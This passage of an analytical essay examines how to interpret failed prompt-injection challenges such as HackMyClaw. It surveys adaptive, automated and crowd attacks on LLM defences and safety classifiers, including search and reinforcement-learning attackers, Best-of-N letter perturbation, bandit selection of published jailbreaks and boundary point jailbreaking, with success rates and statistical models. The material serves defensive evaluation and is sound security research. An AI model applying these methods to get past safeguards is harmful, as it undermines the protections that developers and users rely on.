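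Nasr and colleagues describe every attack as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how well each one worked, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next ones. The scores show how close each attempt came to succeeding, which attackers in HackMyClaw could not see. Without scores, Nasr and colleagues note, the search is more or less random, because an attacker who learns only that an attempt failed has no hint of what to change.

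They used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks calculate which words to swap. They are unreliable on text, and the researchers used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack. The model makes five attempts in a session, sees the output and score each time, and goes through 32 sessions for each task. Training then makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely.
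- Search has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, while a second model grades each new one from 1 to 10. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attack took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, and the table gives the best automated result for each. In the tests of filters, the model behind the filter was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

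| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
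| MetaSecAlign | Similar training, tested on agents | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text (a Google product) | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model repeating a secret key | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

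The rates come from different benchmarks, and the Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of its own, so the table doesn't rank the defences. But no defence in the table came close to its original result. MetaSecAlign's originally reported attack success rate, for example, was 2%.

The first three defences in the table work through the prompt, as Fiu's fifteen lines did. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and the kinds that worked without them. This makes it more likely that Fiu's model or the conditions of the contest, rather than the fifteen lines, stopped the attacks on HackMyClaw.

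The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, show that a null result can be misleading. A standard fixed attack had a 0% success rate against the model, both without a defence and with each of seven defences. If the fixed attack ran on the same 80 scenarios as the search program, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its success rate at about 3.7%, but that bound would not apply to an attacker who could change the attack. The search program succeeded in 75% of the scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

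Attacks can also fail for some time before they work. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker at first scored badly on every attempt. Midway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker quickly improved them into a reliable attack. A tester with a smaller budget could have stopped before that point and reported that the defence held.

Automated scores can also mislead in the other direction. In an early version of the StruQ test, the attacking program learned to repeat a phrase, which raised its score without meaningfully getting around the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

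### People and the search program on the same scenarios

The human competition and the search program shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defence and a model. Between them, the human attackers broke all 29. The search program broke 20 of them (69%) within 800 queries. Only three people tried all 29. The best of the three broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

The best individual and the program therefore differ by only about two scenarios, which is too few to say that one was better. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than others, so it's unclear how hard the best individual was trying. The crowd's advantage over the program is much more convincing, but up to 500 people attacked each scenario independently, while the program had one run. Nasr and colleagues report large differences between the program's runs and think it would do considerably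 better with several. For example, if the program has a one in five chance of breaking a scenario in a single run, it has about an 89% chance of breaking it at least once in ten independent runs.

A crowd can also do better than its best member because people have different strengths, as Maillart and colleagues suggested about bug hunters. At least one person succeeded in each of the nine scenarios where the program failed. An organiser who hired only the best individual would have missed the weaknesses in about seven of the 29 scenarios.

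HackMyClaw's larger crowd had the same advantage and still failed on its one scenario. But the entrants in this competition could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it handled their text, could win more money, and attacked different models.

### Low rates per submission

The success rate is much lower if we divide by the number of submissions. The table compares the human rates with the search program's results for the same defences. The ranges in the human column cover different reasoning settings of the same model.

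| Defence and model | Human success per submission | Search success per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching, GPT-5 Mini | 0.2% to 0.3% | 69% |
| Spotlighting, GPT-5 Mini | 0.4% to 0.9% | 47% |
| PromptGuard, GPT-5 Mini | 1.0% to 1.3% | 75% |
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% to 0.4% | 89% |

The human figure counts single submissions, including those from beginners, while the program had up to 800 queries to break a scenario. If each submission independently had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 800 would succeed about 80% of the time. The first row is therefore compatible with people and the program being about equally good, and these columns don't show that the program was hundreds of times better.

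The tasks and the definition of success also differed. The human rate for each defence comes from one task, and the program's rate comes from 80 scenarios. In the competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent finished its user's job as well as the attacker's, whereas the program had to achieve only the attacker's goal. Competitors earned more points for shorter texts, so some of their failures were probably attempts to shorten an attack that already worked.

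Comparisons between defended and undefended versions are also hard to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The defence is unlikely to have helped attackers that much. People may have perfected an attack on the undefended version and then used it on the defended one, or better attackers may have spent more time on the defended version.

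The very low rates are the most relevant to HackMyClaw. For three of the defended set-ups, the published human success rate is 0.0%, although Nasr and colleagues say that competitors beat every challenge. Either the figure was rounded down from less than 0.05%, or it reflects the stricter definition of success. If it was rounded, the true rate would be in the range that HackMyClaw's 6,000 emails allow for Fiu, and a rate that low can still include a winning attack.

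### How much help the attackers had

Nasr and colleagues gave their attack programs more help than many real attackers would have. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing each defence, and the search program could see a filter's confidence score. They also assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Their percentages are evidence that successful attacks exist but don't estimate how often an ordinary attacker succeeds.

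Knowing how the defence worked helped the attack on MELON but was not necessary. Using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the search program succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and in 95% with full knowledge. The human competitors did not know that there might be a defence, and they still broke every challenge. Scale's attackers saw only what a user of a chat service sees.

Feedback can make a bigger difference when the target is strong. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had a group of cooperating AI agents attack several models in 100 scenarios. They counted the scenarios broken within 150 queries, first with the target's written reasoning hidden from the attackers and then with it visible. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, it broke 27 scenarios without the reasoning and 39 with it. Against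 the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon, it broke none without the reasoning and eight with it. A tester who hid the reasoning would have reported no successful attacks on a model that a better-informed attacker could break.

Tests can also give attackers more tries than they would get in practice. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search program's successful runs took a median of 13 queries without a defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker with a private copy can easily make the 33 additional queries for PIGuard, but a live system that bans persistent senders might block the attacker before the attack succeeds. A defence that fails in this kind of test may therefore still have some practical value.

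Whether generous access is realistic therefore depends largely on whether an attacker can get a copy of the system. Anyone could have built a copy of Fiu, but an assistant that a company runs itself with secret filters is harder to copy. Attackers can still build a substitute, and Carlini and Wagner showed that this can work well against image programs. They trained a substitute on different pictures and attacked that. In their test on handwritten digits, 90% of the resulting attacks on the randomised defence also fooled the real target. For language models, the Arena's transfer experiment suggests that success depends a great deal on which model the attacker practises on.

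The objection about access is therefore strongest when strangers get only a few tries at a closed product, and weak when the software is open, the attacker is an insider, or the defender claims security even against attackers who know the design.

### From a research defence to a whole product

Most of the 12 defences were research projects that Nasr and colleagues tested one at a time. A commercial assistant may combine a well-trained model with filters, limits on what the agent can do, and people who watch for suspicious activity. Rando and colleagues mention the view that such a complex system might be secure enough even if it only makes successful attacks improbable.

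Layers help less against an adaptive attacker than multiplying their failure rates would predict. If two layers each stop 90% of generic attacks and fail independently, only 1% of those attacks get past both. But an adaptive attacker keeps changing one attack until both layers let it through, much as Carlini and Wagner fooled a labelling program and its detector together. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters.

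The best direct evidence about a product comes from a smaller experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service, with all of its protections switched on. A version of their agent group broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. In their main experiment, their strongest attacker broke 99 of 100 scenarios against the same model without the protections. The protections may explain some of the difference, but the second attacker was also stronger, had up to 320 queries, and faced different tasks.

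The choice of attack made a large difference on the same 80 scenarios. The only reproducible adaptive attack that Kurakin and colleagues could find as open-source software succeeded in just two of them. A company that tested its product with that attack would have reported a success rate of 2.5%, a third of the new attack's rate.

Some defences look strong because they make the system less useful. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 74% of the ordinary tasks in Nasr and colleagues' benchmark. With PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best, it completed 39%. One of Scale's attackers said they wouldn't want to use any of the defended models because all of them were too safe. Testers who use adaptive attacks will miss this loss of usefulness unless they also measure performance on ordinary tasks.

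### Repeat tests and defences that held

Researchers who repeated parts of this work in 2026 found smaller but substantial effects. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The highest success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had resisted fixed attacks best. On another small model, the average increase was 11.5 percentage points. These rates are well below those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, perhaps because the attackers used general methods instead of designing one for each defence.

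A test from April is closer to HackMyClaw, because the attacker was trying to extract secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that read a model's responses and improved its attempts over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups and eventually broke every one that relied on the model to protect itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation as Fiu's model, took longer to break than its competitors from Google and OpenAI but still leaked all three secrets. This is a reason not to credit the model alone with HackMyClaw's result, although it does not mean that Fiu would have leaked its file by email.

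One defence survived that test, an ordinary program that checked each response before it reached the user. No secret got through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is much easier to reason about than a language model because it follows fixed rules that an attacker's prompt can't change. But it still has to detect a secret that someone has translated, encoded or split into pieces, and it doesn't stop an agent from deleting files or sending money to the wrong person.

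Other defences control the agent's actions in a similar way. Progent, for example, checks each action against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on a small open model. On average over three runs, fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they wrote specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

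This is encouraging, but the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed ones it was supposed to improve on. By Athalye and colleagues' reasoning, a better-informed attack should do at least as well, so the low figure probably reflects chance or a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten template and say that a stronger, optimised attack has yet to be tried. They also argue that developers have mostly tested this class of defences on fixed attacks, which is how the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* came to look so strong.

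The design of some of these systems gives a better reason to expect them to resist attacks. CaMeL, another of them, plans from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, and a conventional program then carries out the plan. An email can affect the contents of a summary, for example, but it can't add a step that sends a file to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their tests because an attack would have been certain to fail in most of the selected scenarios, so their 12 successes aren't evidence that every kind of defence fails.

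An agent protected this way must plan in advance, so it can't do jobs that depend on what an email asks for. According to figures quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. Its developers also found indirect routes by which information could leak. The guarantee is stronger than evidence from a run of failed attacks because it follows from the design, but it covers only the attacks that the design rules out.

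The models have also become more resistant. Kurakin and colleagues say human attacks on the latest models are close to saturation, because attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They also cite *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) for the finding that optimisation methods work less well on larger, newer models.

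Their own experiment shows the risk of relying on such results. Three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, each with up to 150 queries per scenario, and broke none. Together they had up to 45,000 attempts, more than seven times as many as HackMyClaw received. In a separate run, one of the three broke about 1% of the scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 with its full budget.

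Kurakin and colleagues ran these tests without Google's external protections, and the attacker tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. A model might follow an unrelated instruction to record someone's blood pressure but refuse one to steal a password. The 34% therefore measures how often the model followed the attacker's instructions rather than how often an attack would have caused harm.

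The figure of less than 1% for human attacks may also understate what human attackers can do, because it comes from sending old attacks to new models. Fixed tests of this kind have misled developers since 2017. The people who wrote the attacks had adapted them to earlier models, and they might do considerably better if they could work on the new ones.

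## Allowing for automated attackers

HackMyClaw banned automated mass-sending, so its null result is mostly about people who each sent a few emails. A program can make far more attempts than a person would, make better ones, and enable attacks by people who lack the skill to attack alone. The search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* combined the first two, but we should consider them separately because we can infer different things about each from a record of failed human attempts.

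### More attempts

The simplest automated attack sends the same request repeatedly with small random changes. Hughes and colleagues introduced a well-known version, Best-of-N jailbreaking, in 2024. Their program randomly changed the letters or capitalization of a harmful request, sent the result, and tried again until the model answered. It needed no understanding of the model, and its success rate kept rising with the number of attempts.

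The rise was regular enough for Hughes and colleagues to fit a curve to it, but the slope differed between attacks, models and judges, and nobody knew it in advance. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the curve by differences between requests. Suppose each attempt at a given request succeeds with probability θ, so that N attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. If θ varies from request to request according to a Beta(a, b) distribution, the share of requests that at least one of N attempts breaks is

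ASR(N) = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b).

B is the beta function, the constant that makes the probabilities in a Beta distribution add up to 1. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). With a = 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve that share, and with a = 0.25, sixteen times as many.

Jones and colleagues' extreme value forecasts estimate how well the best of many different inputs will work, whereas this model forecasts what happens when someone keeps trying the same request. Feng and colleagues tested it on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two models and two judges. They made 100 attempts at each request and forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 points for a method that used each request's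 observed success rate as its true rate. That method does badly because it assumes a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, even though its true rate might be one in 500.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes did worse on the first attempt than a program trained to write adversarial additions, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained program.

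HackMyClaw corresponds to a single request in this model, since everyone wanted the same file. Suppose all 6,000 attempts shared one unknown success rate, drawn from Beta(0.5, 500), which has an average of about one in 1,000. The chance of no success is then

B(0.5, 6,500) / B(0.5, 500) ≈ √(500 / 6,500) ≈ 28%.

If the rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of a null result would be 0.999 to the power of 6,000, or 0.25%. The Beta distribution has the same average, but it gives substantial probability to much lower rates, which make a null result unsurprising.

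The 6,000 failures don't make a program's success unlikely, though. After them, the distribution becomes Beta(0.5, 6,500), and a program that made a million more attempts of the same quality would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. It would take more than 300,000 people sending three emails each to make that many attempts.

### Cases that never break

The 92% depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook. Under a Beta distribution no request has a success rate of exactly zero, so enough attempts will eventually break everything. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, had data that did not look like this. They attacked three open models protected by SAGE, a defence that tells the model to assess each request before answering it. Their program put each of 100 harmful requests into a disguised format and sent it 100 times. Many requests never broke, so when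 they extrapolated to more attempts they added a group with a success rate of zero. If p₀ is the share of requests in that group, the formula becomes

ASR(N) = (1 − p₀) × [1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)],

and the curve levels off at 1 − p₀ instead of 100%. Even this version did not fit.

| Model behind SAGE | Measured, 100 attempts | Fitted, 100 attempts | Forecast, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
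| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

Every forecast for 1,000 attempts was lower than the success rate already reached at 100. Zhang and colleagues sensibly drew no conclusion from the forecasts. They blame the assumed shape of the distribution, because a single Beta could not represent both the requests that broke on nearly every attempt and the many that broke only rarely. They also used a different fitting method from Feng and colleagues, whose preferred forecast starts from the measured success rate and so must match it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the assumed shape than against the method as a whole.

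Allowing for unbreakable cases can greatly change an extrapolation. Suppose an observer gives a 50% chance that no email of the kind people sent could ever break Fiu, and a 50% chance that the success rate comes from Beta(0.5, 500). After 6,000 failures, the probability of the first possibility rises to 78%. The chance that another million attempts would include a success is then 20%, compared with 92% if the observer had assumed only the Beta distribution. We can't tell from HackMyClaw's data which assumption is better, because a success rate of zero and a rate of one in ten million would both almost certainly have produced 6,000 failures.

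A case may also be unbreakable only for the attack in use. Against SAGE on the Llama model, random letter changes broke 3 of the 100 requests in 100 attempts each, while the disguised format broke 67. The second attack therefore broke at least 64 requests that looked unbreakable under the first, so an estimate of p₀ from one attack gives no upper limit on how many requests a better attack can break.

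Large automated tests can have errors of their own. Zhang and colleagues found that in some of their early runs, the hundred attempts at each request were identical, because the disguised text never changed and they had set the model to give its most likely answer. They repeated all the runs with random sampling switched on.

A judge's mistakes also accumulate when one success in many attempts is enough. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked automated judges for ten verdicts on each answer and counted a success only if all ten agreed. Measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with the largest fall for Best-of-N. This rule is too strict for some purposes, because it discards a harmful answer if the judge misses it in just one of the ten verdicts. But Zhang and colleagues also found far fewer successes when they counted only answers with usable detail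 (24, 8 and 1 instead of 67, 22 and 15). Published rates for automated jailbreaks therefore probably overstate the harm. This matters less for a contest like HackMyClaw, where anyone can check whether a leaked key is the right one.

### Better attempts

Repeating a weak attack is often a poor use of attempts. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, reports that fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each of the frontier models it tested. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after a refusal, usually within one or two rewrites. HackMyClaw's participants had no refusals to work from, so their emails were closer to the templates.

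An attacking model's success depends on how capable it is compared with its target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would not refuse. Each attacker used up to four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

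More capable models were better attackers and harder targets, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If A is the attacker's exam score, T the target's, and p the share of requests broken, the typical relationship was

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 × [log(A / (1 − A)) − log(T / (1 − T))] − 0.79.

This is almost the Rasch model, with exam scores in place of skill and difficulty. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker would score 89.8%, and the formula gives the following success rates.

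| Target's exam score | Human attacker scoring 89.8% | AI attacker with the same score as the target |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 31% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% | 31% |
| 98% | 2% | 31% |

If this is even roughly right, human challenges will become less and less informative about automated attackers. People would almost never succeed against the strongest target in the table, but an equally capable AI attacker would still break nearly a third of the requests.

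The percentages are not very reliable. An exam score is an odd measure of how well a person can attack a model, and near the top of the scale a small error in the score changes the forecast a lot. Four early Llama models resisted far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, which also made some of them refuse harmless requests. People can also reuse a trick from one request on the next, which these attackers could not do. The general pattern has held up better. In Kurakin and colleagues' much newer experiment, weaker Gemini models did far worse against Gemini 4 Argon than a copy of Argon did.

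AI agents can now also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote attack algorithms, tested them and built on the results without human help. Their algorithms beat more than 30 existing ones. Against a safety model from OpenAI, the best of them succeeded on up to 80% of unseen requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with at most 50% for the existing algorithms. The agents could see inside the model they attacked, which an outsider can't do with a closed product. But algorithms they developed on unrelated models also worked against a large version of MetaSecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

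*AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that can rewrite its entire attack program. The agent found strategies that worked on five families of models at low cost. It did better when it could change the program freely than when it could only combine ready-made parts or adjust settings, although the researchers compared these on only one model. Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks now looks too strong.

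### A safeguard that had mostly withstood people

An automated attack has since beaten Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for which people found only one clear universal jailbreak in the 3,700 hours of the public demonstration. In November 2025, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), attacked the version that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against questions about biological weapons (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). Their program found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic confirmed that these would have met its bounty's standard.

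The program learned only whether the system had blocked each query. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, it needed about 660,000 queries, which cost $330. On a test of how much technical detail the model gave away, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the researchers added basic prompting. OpenAI's corresponding safeguard for GPT-5 also failed after about 800,000 queries, which cost $210.

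The $330 isn't comparable to the $55,000 that Anthropic paid the demonstration's winners. The $330 leaves out months of research, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. The program also attacked only the classifiers. The researchers got past the model's own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had found. The safeguards had also changed since the demonstration, and so had the questions, which had been about chemical weapons.

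Once the program existed, however, others could reuse it. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the same attack got 92% to 100% of its queries past the deployed classifier on three Claude models, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. One of the three was Opus 4.6, the model behind Fiu. This is weak evidence about whether an email could have extracted Fiu's secret, because the test involved a biology filter and a user who attacks the model directly. But it shows that a safeguard can resist people for thousands of hours and still fail reliably against a program.

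### More people able to attack

Someone who can't invent an attack can still use other people's, but has to find out which of the many published jailbreaks work on a particular model. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik et al., 2026) automates this choice with a bandit algorithm, which divides its attempts between trying new jailbreaks and reusing the ones that have worked more often. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing many machines with unknown odds has to make the same kind of choice.

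The researchers gave it 70 known jailbreaks and tested it on 15 open-weight models. After learning from about 9,000 practice requests, the best version succeeded on 97% of the test requests on average, with five tries at each. On one OpenAI model, it succeeded 49% of the time with a single try, while a jailbreak that was among the best on other models succeeded only 6% of the time. A novice who copied the most popular jailbreak would have thought that model fairly safe.

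The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because the models answered 44% of the same requests without any jailbreak. When Shukla and colleagues left the algorithm only the ten worst jailbreaks, its better versions still got answers to about half of the requests, barely more than with no jailbreak. In a small trial on Grok, a closed model from xAI, they succeeded 21% of the time after learning on a small Llama model. The study included no novices either. It shows that a simple program can replace one part of an expert's judgement, but not that untrained people will use it successfully.

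Wider access changes the mix of attackers in a crowd, and even a modest change can greatly reduce the chance that everyone fails. When one person in 10,000 was an expert who succeeded half the time, 2,000 people had about a 90% chance of all failing. If a tool gives the same ability to one person in 500, that chance falls to 14%. A null result from before the tool appeared would therefore be almost no evidence of how the same number of people would do afterwards.

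### What developers' figures show about extra attempts

We can check some of this reasoning on prompt injection using Anthropic's system cards. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in an unprotected graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder than others.

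The two figures are compatible with very different forecasts. A Beta distribution with a = 0.29 and b = 1.35 fits both and implies that at least one of 2,000 attempts would succeed 89% of the time. The figures fit equally well if 21.4% of the scenarios are unbreakable and each attempt at the rest has a 22.6% chance of success, in which case further attempts would achieve practically nothing. The test may also have been small, since 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios would give 78.6% and the 57.1% measured with safeguards.

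The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the average rate per attempt, 200 attempts could break anywhere from 0.41% of scenarios, if a few always broke and the rest never did, to 56%, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives a range from 2.09% to 98.5%. Fable 5 is probably the more resistant of the two, but someone who expects a persistent attacker needs to know how the successes were distributed across scenarios.

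Comparing cards from different months is riskier. The attack success rate was zero for Opus 4.6 in its coding test and 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8. A stronger attacker or a harder test seems a more likely explanation for the increase than Anthropic's models becoming weaker.

Outside tests help with this because they can run the same attacks on many developers' models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In Anthropic's other tests of attacks on agents, it did about as well as Opus 4.8. Persistence also mattered against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker broke more than twice as many scenarios with its full budget as it did within 150 queries.

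### Defenders can automate too

Defenders can run the same programs before attackers do, with better access and no risk of a ban. *Claudini* recommends automated attack research as the minimum test for any new defence. Developers also learn from attacks. AISI gave Anthropic and OpenAI its results before publishing them, and both companies developed specific countermeasures.

Attackers still have an advantage because they need only one method that works, while a defender has to find and block every method an attacker might discover. Panfilov and colleagues cite research in which attackers gained more from additional computing power than defenders gained by training their models on attacks. A deployed model also stays the same while attackers get better tools. They therefore advise developers to retest existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. This advice seems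 right, and it applies equally to old null results.

Rate limits and detection are a stronger reply, because they make each attempt more expensive. AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, and its program triggered many flags. Suppose half of its 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system had been flagged, the company banned an account after 100 flags, and each new account cost $5. The attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts for $16,500, fifty times the cost of the queries. That would deter most amateurs, though perhaps not someone who planned to use the jailbreak many times. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, since an automated search is much easier to recognise from its queries together than from each one alone.

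These measures do little against an attack that needs only one or two rewrites, as most of the successful ones in AI4I's tests did. An attacker can also search for a working attack on another system. When Shukla and colleagues trained their algorithm on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and then attacked the 27-billion version, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 89% when it had trained on the target itself. A private copy of Fiu would still send every email to Anthropic's model, so Anthropic could notice the search even though Irarrázaval couldn't. If the assistant ran on an open-weight model, nobody but the attacker would see the search.

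How much repetition helps also depends on how the defence makes its decisions. SAGE has the model judge a request and answer it in one go, so each attempt gives it another chance to misjudge. When Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness from the Llama model's answers, the number of requests broken within 100 attempts fell from 59 to 16 with SAGE, but only from 96 to 83 with no defence. They recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same text, which Fiu didn't have. But a fixed verdict doesn't stop an attacker who keeps changing the text. One separate filter let through attacks that broke 13 of 100 requests when the text stayed the same, and 57 when the wording varied.

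A limit on each sender also protects less as the number of senders grows. If the success rate of attacks on Fiu were drawn from Beta(0.5, 500), one person limited to 20 attempts would have about a 2% chance of getting the secret. Three hundred people with 20 attempts each would together have a 72% chance, the same as one person with 6,000. To prevent that, a defender has to connect attempts from different senders and become stricter with all of them. Fiu's memory had a similar effect by accident.

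## Designing and reporting a more informative challenge

Irarrázaval could have learned much more from the same 2,000 people by changing the contest's conditions, although most of the changes would have been more expensive or reduced participation. Sending the failed emails to other assistants can still recover some of what he missed.

### Choosing the conditions

If organisers tell participants how the defence works, a null result applies to attackers who have studied it. HackMyClaw did this after the first few days. But participants can then practise on private copies, where the organiser can't count their attempts. A company that uses the same defence in its products also tells real attackers how it works.

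A challenge that compares several models has a reason to hide which model each participant is attacking. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues gave the models false names and shuffled them for each participant, so that nobody could choose a model by reputation. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, which made the comparison fairer.

Participants should also see the assistant's replies so they can adapt to them. Irarrázaval left replies out because of the cost, but a limited number would have been affordable. His June post puts the model's usage at just over $500 for more than 6,000 emails, or about eight cents each. At that price, 50 invited people could each have tried ten ideas, with 20 emails per idea, for about $800. The true cost would be higher, because Fiu would have to write replies and reread each conversation as it grew. An organiser who wants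 to keep the live assistant silent, as many owners would, can offer replies on a practice copy that holds a different secret.

The assistant should start each conversation with a fresh context. Irarrázaval eventually set Fiu up to do this for every email, but the June post does not say when, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 6,000 emails came after the change. The organiser should also mix in legitimate emails and record how well the assistant handles them. This costs a little more, but it shows whether the assistant resists attacks merely by refusing everything.

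The prize should be close to what a real attack would be worth, or skilled people will have better uses for their time. Few organisers can afford that for a target such as the finance director's mailbox, which was worth $400,000 to the attacker. Organisers can instead pay known experts by the hour, whether or not the attack succeeds. Five experts working 40 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $20,000, the same as the cost of the attacker's month of work. An hourly fee makes a system that looks strong as attractive to work on as one that looks weak, but it will not buy a technique worth more than the fee.

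A short registration form would have put some people off, but the organiser could have used it to ask entrants how many hours they spent, what they had broken before, and whether they had rehearsed on a copy. The organiser needs these answers from people who gave up as well as from those who kept going. A warm-up target of known difficulty would also help, because people judge their own skill poorly.

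Finally, an automated attacker should work towards the same goal as the human participants, but on a separate copy so that its traffic doesn't alert the assistant the humans are attacking. Even if queries cost little, someone has to build the program and get the model provider's permission to run it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search for software flaws, recommends publishing the number of runs, the cost of the failed ones, the time to the first useful finding and the total spending on computation. The same figures would help here, because a program that breaks the assistant in one run out of 50 poses a different threat from one that breaks it every time, yet organisers could truthfully report either as a success.

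### Planting a weakness

Even in a well-designed challenge, attackers may all fail because they were not skilled enough. A positive control checks for this by giving them a target that a competent attacker should be able to break. If they fail on that target too, their failure on the real one is little evidence that it is secure.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues built such a control for programs that label pictures. They replaced only the last layer of the defended program. For each test picture, they trained the new layer to distinguish slightly altered versions from versions altered as much as the rules allowed. The new program therefore gave the second group a different label, which guaranteed that at least one permitted alteration would fool it. They then ran the developers' original attack on this program and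 counted how often it found such an alteration.

Zimmermann and colleagues required a success rate of at least 95%. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack the developers had used in their own tests fell below that rate. One attack found an alteration only 4% of the time, because an error in the testing code let part of the program change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the error and gave the attack more steps, it succeeded every time. Against the real defence, it reduced the share of pictures labelled correctly from the published 60% to 1% or less.

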